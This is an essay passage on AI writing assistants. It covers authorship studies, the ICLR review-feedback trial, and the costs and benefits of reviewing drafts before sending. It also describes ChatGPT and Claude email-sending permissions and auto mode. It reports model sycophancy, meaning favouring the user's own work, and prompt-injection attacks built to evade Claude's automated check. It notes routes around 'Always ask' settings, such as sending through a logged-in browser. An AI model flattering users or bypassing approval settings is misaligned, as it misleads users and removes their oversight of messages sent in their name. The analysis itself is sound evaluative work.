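People also put their names to texts that they don't feel are theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and publish them on a website. Participants wrote one postcard themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI-written one, chose one of three, and were given one. They then filled in the author's name and later rated whom each text should belong to on a scale from −50 ("me") to 50 ("AI").

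Participants tended to say that the three AI-written postcards belonged to the AI. Yet for each one, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI in the author field. Most of the rest gave their own names. One explained that "people would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered" to write. Others compared the AI to a tool. Seventeen of the 30 thought that labelling AI-assisted texts should not be compulsory.

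In a second study, 96 people each received two postcards from the same AI-written collection, one presented as the work of an AI and the other as the work of a person called Sasha. This time participants chose the authors from a menu, and 71 (74%) credited the AI, while 79 credited Sasha. The menu may explain the difference between the studies, because it reminded people that they could name an AI. The studies had different participants and tasks, so comparing them doesn't prove this, but designers could easily try a menu.

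Pressing Send or filling in an author field is therefore poor evidence that someone feels like an author. In the second study, the correlation between feeling that the text belonged to the AI and crediting the AI was only 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match. The stakes were also low, because the trip to New York and the friend receiving the postcard were imaginary. Maria might be more careful with a letter of condolence, or more reluctant to admit she had help.

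### What makes a text feel like one's own

For *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), Zhang, Bu and Dhillon built an editor meant to protect the writer's feeling of authorship. It made suggestions only when the writer asked, limited each to one sentence, and showed it in grey until the writer accepted it. The 176 participants wrote a business email without AI, a project proposal with ordinary suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", presented as a writing coach. Half of the participants also gave the software a sample of their earlier writing so it could match their style.

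After each task, participants rated their sense of ownership, responsibility, and personal and emotional connection to the text. On a seven-point scale, their average rating was 1.03 points lower for the AI-assisted proposal and 0.85 points lower for the AI-assisted cover letter than for the unassisted email. They felt less like the author of the assisted texts even though they had requested every suggestion and deliberately accepted it. Roughly 30% of the words in those texts came from the AI.

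Matching the writer's style raised ownership by 0.43 points, less than half of the drop caused by the ordinary suggestions. Without style matching, the cover letters had many stock phrases about an "innovative mindset". The improvement was larger with Emma than with the ordinary suggestions.

| What changed | Effect on felt ownership | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary suggestions instead of no AI | Down 1.03 points out of 7 | Zhang and colleagues |
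| Suggestions from a "coach" instead of no AI | Down 0.85 points out of 7 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Suggestions in the writer's own style | Up 0.43 points out of 7 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Feeling 10 points more in control, on a 100-point scale | Up about 2 points out of 100 | Draxler and colleagues |
| Editing 30 words instead of accepting the text as it is | No reliable difference | Draxler and colleagues |
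| A model trained on the writer's own texts | No reliable difference | Draxler and colleagues |

In the first two rows, the kind of text changed along with the use of the assistant. Everyone wrote the email alone and the cover letter with Emma, so part of the drop may come from how people feel about proposals and cover letters. The experiment also can't show whether short suggestions, grey text or waiting for a request helped, because every assisted task had all three. Zhang and colleagues recommend these features, but based mainly on earlier research. They also cite a study by Joshi and Vogel (2025) in which requiring people to write longer instructions for the AI reduced the loss of ownership.

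The two studies seem to disagree about personalisation. Draxler and colleagues had only 15 people in each group, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also told all participants that the AI had learned their writing style, whether or not it had. In the later study, only the personalised group provided a writing sample, so some of the 0.43 points may come from contributing a sample or from expecting a better match.

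Writers whose assistant matched their style felt more ownership of the text but used more of the AI's words, by about five percentage points. If an assistant imitates Maria well enough, she may feel that a letter is hers even though she contributed less to it. Designers who care about authorship therefore need more than that feeling alone to judge whether they have succeeded.

But participants in the 2026 study also rated their mental effort about 0.9 points lower on a seven-point scale when they had AI help, and the quality of their texts stayed about the same, apart from a small drop for the proposals. Maria may not care whether a complaint about headphones expresses her personality, though she probably would care whether a wedding speech did.

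### An assistant that only comments

A feedback-only assistant comments on what the user has written but supplies no replacement text, so the user can't insert a sentence without reading it. If Maria writes that repairs in her building have become rare, the assistant might ask, "Since when?" She decides whether the question matters and types the answer herself. Del Giglio's tutor for medical researchers is less strict because it offers a draft after three substantive answers.

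The largest test of this design took place at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference where researchers review papers submitted by other researchers. Authors often complain that reviews are vague, for example calling a paper "not novel" without explaining why. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive comments from an AI system.

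An hour after a reviewer posted a selected review, the system examined it for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of a language model each proposed comments. A third combined them, a fourth removed any that were inaccurate or petty, and a fifth put them in a standard format. The software then checked, among other things, whether the comments were constructive. If they failed, it tried once more, and if they failed again, it posted none. The reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see the comments, but the paper's authors could not, and only the reviewer could change the review.

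| | Not selected | Selected for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | 22,364 | 22,467, of which 18,946 received comments |
| Reviewer revised the review | 9.4% | 26.6% of those that received comments |
| Average words added | 7 | 21 |
| Average length of the authors' response | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's reply to it | 110 words | 116 words |

Most of the selected reviews that received no comments were already good enough, so the 26.6% leaves out some of the best reviews. But the 5,031 revised reviews make up 22.4% of all selected reviews, more than twice the share revised in the control group. The comments clearly led many reviewers to do more work. Almost three quarters of those who received comments made no real change, as one would expect if they felt free to ignore the advice.

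The evidence that reviews improved is weaker. Two AI researchers compared 100 original reviews with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a post by Zou and Thakkar on the conference's blog, says that the feedback improved quality "in 89% of the cases". But the 100 examples came only from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the comments. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that people who judge reviews are biased by length. The results suggest that reviewers who followed the advice usually wrote better, or at least fuller, reviews.

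Feedback-only assistants can help with emails too. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 198 people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They had to type the first drafts themselves and then consult an AI that could comment but not write. An AI grader scored the revised emails about 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale. But everyone received feedback, so some of the improvement might have come from just rereading the email.

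### Advice can steer too

A critic could reply that a comment also influences the writer, and that leaving out the replacement text merely hides this. In the ICLR trial, for example, one reviewer complained that a paper tested its method on too few visual tasks. The system, which couldn't edit the review, suggested asking how the method might be adapted to other tasks and gave two sample questions. The reviewer pasted both into the review word for word.

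Designers can close this gap by forbidding sample sentences. Another reviewer in the trial received a more open question about why a mathematical assumption was a problem, and answered with a detailed comparison to two earlier papers. The reviewer supplied the knowledge and the words, although the AI had chosen the subject.

An assistant that only comments on a text still influences it by choosing what to comment on. If it questions every argument Maria makes for a rent cap and none that she makes against it, her letter may end up opposing the cap even though she typed every word. Comments can also lead to larger changes than rewording does. In 2026, ICML, another AI conference, gave authors AI feedback on their papers before submission, and it reports that such feedback lets them repair gaps in their theory and run new experiments.

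At ICLR the advice doesn't seem to have changed reviewers' verdicts much. The average change in scores was about the same with and without feedback. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of those with none, a difference that could be chance. But Thakkar and colleagues had designed the system to clarify existing criticisms without adding new ones. The trial is good evidence that advice can be fairly neutral when its designers want it to be, but we can learn little from it about an assistant that takes sides.

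Flattery is a subtler form of steering. Naveed and Fain gave a language model the same arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without a statement that the user had written them. When one response was more positive than the other, the model favoured the work presented as the user's own 79.5% of the time. Instructing the model to put accuracy before agreement reduced this to 64.4%, where 50% would mean no favouritism. In a separate part of the study, people who discussed political topics with the more accurate version rated it as less respectful and less satisfying. Maria might therefore prefer an assistant that tells her the letter is fine.

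As the objection shows, any assistant that helps a writer also influences her, as friends and editors do. But a comment in the margin is easier to recognise as somebody else's opinion than grey suggested text at the end of her own sentence. The experiment on standardised testing gives this some support, because the same arguments shifted people's views less when presented as a separate list than when suggested as they wrote. However, people saw the list before writing, not after a first draft as they would with comments, so comparing biased comments with biased suggestions directly would give stronger evidence.

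Feedback-only assistance is probably safer for opinions and personal letters, especially if the user writes a draft before seeing any comments. It is a poor choice for routine messages, where Maria wants to save typing, and for people who type with a single switch, because it leaves the typing, the slowest part of the work, to them.

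## When should an assistant ask, and when may it go ahead?

Maria may prefer an assistant that can send routine messages as well as write them. Somebody then has to decide which emails it should show her before sending. Reviewing a draft always takes her time, but it helps only when the draft is wrong and she notices.

### What a review is worth

Let p be the chance that a draft contains a harmful error, L the loss if that draft goes out, d the share of harmful errors that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of reviewing one draft. If the assistant sends everything without asking, the average loss per email is p × L. If Maria reviews every draft, she pays c each time and still bears the loss from the errors she misses. Review pays when the second total is smaller:

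```
c + p × (1 − d) × L  <  p × L
                  c  <  p × d × L
```

Suppose that 2% of drafts contain a harmful error and that each error Maria sends takes her 60 minutes to fix. If she catches 60% of the errors, reviewing a draft saves her about 43 seconds on average. If she catches 13.6%, it saves about 10 seconds. If a short reply takes her 12 seconds to read, reading it is therefore worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. The 2% and the 60 minutes are illustrative, while the catch rates are roughly those of Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers, who were not checking their own emails.

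The loss varies much more between emails than the reading time does. With the same 2% chance of an error, a review is worth:

| Email | Loss if wrong | If she catches 60% | If she catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming lunch with a friend | 5 minutes | 4 seconds | 1 second |
| Agreeing to the plumber's visit | 60 minutes | 43 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Giving notice on the flat | 40 hours | 29 minutes | 6.5 minutes |

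A reviewer, good or poor, should read the last email and could skip the first. An average can hide this difference. If 99 out of 100 errors lose five minutes each and the other loses 100 hours, the average loss is about 65 minutes, although almost every error is trivial.

Maria can also choose how carefully to read. Suppose a three-second look at the recipient and the first line catches 20% of harmful errors, and a full minute with her calendar open catches 80%. If a harmful error would lose her 60 minutes, the quick look saves 14 seconds on average and takes three, while the full check saves 58 and takes 60. For this email, she should glance at the draft and send it.

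A better assistant makes review less valuable. In the earlier example, where errors fall from 10% of drafts to 2% and Maria's catch rate falls from 80% to 30%, the value of a review drops from 288 seconds to 22.

The loss should include harm to other people, such as the plumber who drives to a locked flat. Maria may leave this harm out when she chooses her settings and so ask for too few reviews.

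### Act, ask or do nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz tried to combine the two approaches that Shneiderman and Maes had debated two years earlier. His test program, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, it estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit and save.

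Horvitz chose between these options by expected utility. Each outcome has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user, and the program weights the outcomes by their probabilities. Here is an invented set for an assistant that could send an email:

| | Maria wants it sent | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Send | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1 |

If q is the probability that she wants the email sent, the expected utilities are:

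```
send        = q
ask         = 0.95q + 0.9(1 − q)
do nothing  = 0.5q + (1 − q)
```

Doing nothing is best when q is below 18%, asking is best between 18% and 95%, and sending is best above 95%. These crossing points are Horvitz's thresholds, which LookOut users can set directly or have the program calculate from utilities.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If an unwanted email would do little harm, so that sending it rates 0.7 instead of 0, the upper threshold drops from 95% to 80%. If instead Maria is in the middle of a report and an interruption would take 0.1 off both values for asking, the range for asking shrinks to between 36% and 84%. The assistant should then leave more emails unsent, but also send more without asking.

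This calculation assumes that Maria answers correctly when the assistant asks. Suppose instead that she stops only 13.6% of unwanted emails. Asking then rates about 0.12 when she doesn't want the email sent, and is the best choice only when q is between 66% and 71%. Below that range, the assistant should do nothing. If a user clicks without reading, the assistant therefore has reason to send less in doubtful cases and to stop asking in easy ones.

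The method also needs an accurate estimate of q. If an assistant puts the probability at 97% when it is 90%, it will send emails that it should have asked about. The estimate has to be the probability that Maria wants the exact text sent, because she can be certain that she wants to reply even when the drafted reply contains the wrong day.

LookOut's boldest action was milder than sending a message, because it left the appointment unsaved until the user accepted it. Horvitz also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when a program is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. Similarly, a writing assistant can leave a draft when it isn't confident enough to send.

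If the user ignored LookOut's question, the program waited, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when it calculated that the user probably wanted help, but it always treated silence as a refusal. It also delayed its offers until the user had probably finished reading. In Horvitz's data, people spent more time on longer messages before turning to the calendar, so LookOut adjusted the delay to the message's length.

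### Holding a message back

An undo window is a period after the decision to send a message when the user can still cancel it. Using the earlier figures, a 30-second window would be worth 3.6 seconds per email if Maria noticed 5% of harmful errors during it. She would spend no extra time on the emails she didn't cancel.

She can notice an error only if she knows that the email is waiting. If she presses Send herself, she may remember the dentist within the 30-second window, but that window is useless to her if an assistant sends the email while she is in a meeting. Holding the email until the end of the day would give her a real chance to look, but by then the landlord may have offered the plumber's Thursday slot to another tenant.

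An undo window works well after an approval, as a second chance. It is also useful for emails sent under a standing permission, because the user has already agreed to that kind of email and can still stop a bad one. It can't replace approval, because an assistant that sends whatever Maria fails to cancel treats her silence as consent.

### ChatGPT and Claude start sending email

Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (April 2025) introduced a Gmail connection for Claude, the company's general-purpose assistant. Claude could search a user's email and pull out meeting notes or unfinished tasks, but it couldn't send anything.

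In June 2026, ChatGPT became able to send email from a chat for most paying users of its website who had connected a Gmail or Outlook account. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, a journalist asked it to write up a story idea and send it to his work address. ChatGPT showed a card with the options Allow and Deny. He had to click Details to see the exact email, so he could have approved it without reading it. ChatGPT couldn't send attachments. A less detailed report, *ChatGPT Gets Write Access to Google and Microsoft Productivity Apps*, dates sending through Outlook to March, so the feature may have started before June.

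Anthropic followed in July with Outlook, where an organisation's administrators first had to enable sending, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Gmail came on 18 August. Anthropic told users they would control when Claude needed their approval, and made asking the default. TechRadar nevertheless warned in the headline of *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* that Claude could send emails without asking permission. This was true only if the user or their organisation allowed it. One person on X joked that "the hard part is the apology email it sends next". Another worried that Claude might reveal their costs to a client, or one client's intellectual property to another.

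OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four main permission settings. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before reading or acting. "Allow read actions" lets it read without asking but makes it ask before changing anything. "Allow low-risk actions" approves minor actions automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused. "Allow all actions" removes the prompts for everything the connected service supports. OpenAI labels this setting an elevated risk and leaves it out of the account-wide menu, though it may be available for a single app or account.

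OpenAI says the low-risk setting applies unless something overrides it. The company lists sending an email among the actions that may need extra review, so under this setting Maria will probably see a card before her reply goes out. The card may also offer "Always allow", but not to members of a workplace account or for actions that need additional safety review.

A user can also set up a ChatGPT task that runs whenever a new message reaches her Gmail account. If an action needs approval, the task pauses until she has reviewed that action. ChatGPT could therefore draft a reply to the landlord's email while Maria is asleep, and the reply would wait for her review.

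### What changed for Claude in October

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, in which an automated check replaces the user's approval of each action, would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week. Anthropic had already made it the default in Claude Code in August. The change covered the Pro, Max and Team plans. Administrators of Enterprise plans would get an email before the change reached them.

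Anthropic's help pages are inconsistent about whether Claude can send email. *Use Google Workspace connectors* says that Claude asks by default before it sends, replies to or forwards a message. Another page still describes the Gmail connection as read-only, which is evidently out of date.

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* gives the most specific account. Cowork is the company's agent for office work, and since September Anthropic has been adding its functions to ordinary conversations. Each conversation has a mode, and each tool, such as the one that sends Gmail messages, has its own permission. Together they determine what happens when Claude is about to send an email:

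| Permission for the sending tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Sends | Usually sends without the automated check | Sends |
| Needs approval | Asks | Sends unless the check flags it | Sends |
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Blocked | Doesn't send | Doesn't send | Doesn't send |

In Auto mode, a tool marked "Needs approval" can run without the user's approval. "Always allow" gives even less protection, because it normally skips the automated check too. The exception is a tool that its connector marks as destructive, such as one that deletes data.

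The promise to ask before sending by default seems to describe the "Needs approval" setting in Manual mode. If Maria has a Pro plan, has never chosen a mode and has received the new default, Claude can probably send her reply without showing it to her first. Anthropic advises users who want to approve a tool themselves, "such as one that sends email", to set it to "Always ask", which would be unnecessary if Claude always paused before sending. It also advises users to follow the work closely, or consider returning to Manual, when it involves messages sent in their name.

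Anthropic is introducing "Always ask" gradually, and it doesn't yet fully work in every part of Claude. If Maria later taps "Always allow" for the same tool on her phone, that choice replaces "Always ask". The setting also covers only the tool she selected, so Claude might reach the same result another way, for example by clicking Send in a browser where she is logged in to her email.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers that second route. In the browser's Cowork side panel, Auto is already the default mode. A user in Manual mode can give Claude standing permission to act on a whole website. Claude will still ask before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorisation there. The guide does not list sending a message among these exceptions, so a user who gives Claude standing permission on a webmail site may also be allowing it to send email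 without asking.

Organisations have more control. Enterprise conversations still start in Manual mode, except in the browser side panel, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. Members can skip approval for tools that change things only if a separate setting is turned on. It is off by default, so members approve such tools once per task, though one approval can cover several emails. For a firmer rule, an administrator can let Claude search everyone's email but block it from sending, and individual users can't override this, according to Anthropic.

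### Can an automated check replace the person?

Anthropic's main argument for Auto mode is that its check catches more dangerous actions than people do. When Claude is about to send a message from the browser, a separate check compares the action with the user's original request and blocks it if they don't match, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

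The study of 1,053 testers is the best evidence for this, and the testers' approval would have added very little to the check. If emails followed the same pattern, with the illustrative 2% error rate and 60-minute loss, adding Maria's review to the check would prevent an average loss of about 0.4 seconds per email, which is less time than anyone would need to read one.

But a dangerous command differs from an email with a mistake in it. If Maria writes "tell him Thursday is fine" and the draft agrees to Tuesday, the check could catch the mismatch. If she writes only "answer the landlord", an email agreeing to either day matches her request. The check might also pass a polite sentence that accepts a rent increase. If it catches none of these errors, her review is worth 10 to 43 seconds again. Anthropic's August results are about Claude Code, so they can't show how many bad emails the check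 would stop.

Anthropic also compared real coding sessions with manual approval to those in auto mode, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with the swapped command, because users chose their own mode and the systems may have flagged different kinds of session in each group.

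The results against deliberate attacks are encouraging. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Without the check, only 0.09% succeeded, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed harder attacks to get past the check. The check missed 12% of these at first, and still missed 7% after Anthropic improved it in response.

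Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, doubted that any version of auto mode could stop attacks by malicious programs that the agent has reason to trust. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. For Maria's email, that would mean not allowing the assistant to send it.

Anthropic also says that, among Team and Enterprise customers who had adopted auto mode, people who used it submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) than people who didn't. Anthropic attributes this to fewer interruptions, which is plausible. But programmers who already did more work, or used Claude more, may have been the first to turn auto mode on. Auto mode's users may also have worked on easier tasks or divided their work into smaller pull requests. A randomised trial could separate these explanations, but this figure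 compares people who chose for themselves whether to use auto mode.

A similar figure for email would mean even less, because an email goes straight to its reader, while another person usually reviews a pull request before it becomes part of the program. If Auto mode led Maria to send 25% more emails, she might have finished more errands or just given other people more to read.

Kai, a programmer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, uses auto mode for all his own coding, often in three or four sessions at once, because he doesn't want to "click approve all the time". But when Claude reviews another team's code for him, he switches to interactive mode and reads each review before it goes out.

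### Always ask, or ask by risk?

The simplest policy is to ask before every email. It covers cases the designers never thought of, because nobody has to predict which emails are dangerous. But a person who sends 40 emails a day and takes 20 seconds to approve each one will spend more than 13 minutes a day on approvals, and she may have stopped reading the requests by the thirtieth.

Asking only about risky emails saves most of that time if software can tell which ones are risky. OpenAI considers whether an action affects another service, exposes sensitive information or would be hard to undo. These criteria distinguish sending an email from reading one, but they don't identify which emails are risky to send. Replying "That's fine" is harmless after a lunch invitation but expensive after a notice of a rent increase, so the software also has to check the conversation. The software could require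 approval whenever an email goes to a new recipient, mentions money, accepts a deadline or has an attachment.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 emails are risky. A sorter that flags 90% of the risky emails and 10% of the others would show Maria 45 risky emails and 95 ordinary ones. She would read 140 emails instead of 1,000, but five risky ones would be sent without her seeing them. Asking her about every email would protect her better only if she then missed fewer risky ones than she and the sorter would miss together. If she caught 60% of the risky emails she read in both cases, she would miss 20 by reading everything and 23 with the sorter, including the five it didn't flag.

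With the sorter, she would have three more misses but 860 fewer reviews. She might even do better with it, because nearly a third of what she saw would be risky, giving her more reason to pay attention. But Yan's experiment gives reason not to count on this, since the people who saw fewer prompts approved a larger share of the unrequested actions that reached them.

### Permission earned by a record

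A third approach is to have people approve every reply at first, then let the assistant send the kinds it keeps getting right. Reynar (2026) argues for this in *AI should earn the right to hit send*, written on behalf of this+that, a company that sells such software. In his example, a customer emails to ask what licences for 15 people would cost. An assistant can find the price list, choose the right tier, calculate the total and write the reply. A person can check all of that before the reply goes out, so only sending it is risky.

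This suits price enquiries well, because the replies resemble one another and someone can compare them with the price list. Knowing when the record is long enough is difficult. If errors are independent, 149 correct replies in a row are enough to say with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of replies contain an error. Showing that fewer than 0.5% do would take 598 correct replies in a row.

Those numbers hold only if the reviewer catches every error. If she misses many, a run of approvals depends more on her checking than on the assistant's accuracy. For example, if she catches only 13.6% of errors, an assistant that makes a mistake in one email out of 50 has a two-in-three chance of passing 149 reviews in a row. Even if she catches 60%, the chance is about one in six.

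A company could collect better evidence by having someone thoroughly check a small random sample of replies, and by counting later complaints and corrections. It should keep sampling after it lets the assistant send, because the record can go out of date. For example, Anthropic released three new Claude models between 22 September and 7 October 2026. If an assistant changed models with each release, its permission to send would be based on replies that a different model had written.

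The kinds of email also need narrow definitions. An assistant that has quoted the standard price correctly 600 times has not shown that it can answer customers who ask for a discount. If such a request arrives in the same inbox, the software has to recognise it as a new kind of email and go back to asking the user.

### Is a standing permission explicit consent?

Permissions to send email meet the definition of explicit consent to different degrees:

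| What the user has done | Actively given? | Has she seen the text? | What has she agreed to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved one email after opening the full text | Yes | Yes | That email |
| Scheduled a fixed reminder to 12 named people every Friday | Yes | Yes | Those reminders |
| Switched on "always send meeting confirmations" | Yes | No | A class of emails |
| Chosen "Always allow" for the sending tool | Yes | No | Any email |
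| Left Auto mode on because it was the default | No | No | Nothing specific |

A standing permission can be explicit consent if it specifies the words, the recipients and the times. The Friday reminder qualifies because Maria has seen everything that will go out, much like a bank customer who authorises a batch of payments. The permission can still become outdated, for example if one of the 12 people leaves the group, so she may want it to expire after a few months.

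When the assistant chooses the words, Maria has consented only to a type of email, not to the specific message. That may be all she wants for meeting confirmations, since the type is narrow, she can imagine a typical message, and she can turn the permission off. "Always allow" for the whole sending tool is much broader. She may tap it on a card about the plumber, thinking only of the plumber, and also permit emails to her employer.

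The default Auto mode fails even the first test in the table, because a user who has never opened the menu hasn't chosen a mode. This default resembles the pre-ticked box in Planet49.

Anthropic could reply that the user still has to ask Claude for something, and that the check blocks actions that don't match the request. If Maria types "write to the landlord and send it", she has asked Claude to send an email, whatever the mode. That answers the objection about silence, but she still hasn't read the email. If she types only "deal with the landlord's email", the check has to infer whether she wanted a reply sent.

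Anthropic could get a clearer choice from Maria by having Claude ask her once, the first time it is about to send an email in Auto mode. Claude could show her the draft and let her choose whether to approve each email, allow a described class of emails, or allow all emails, with no option preselected. The last two options would still be standing permissions, but she would at least have given them herself.
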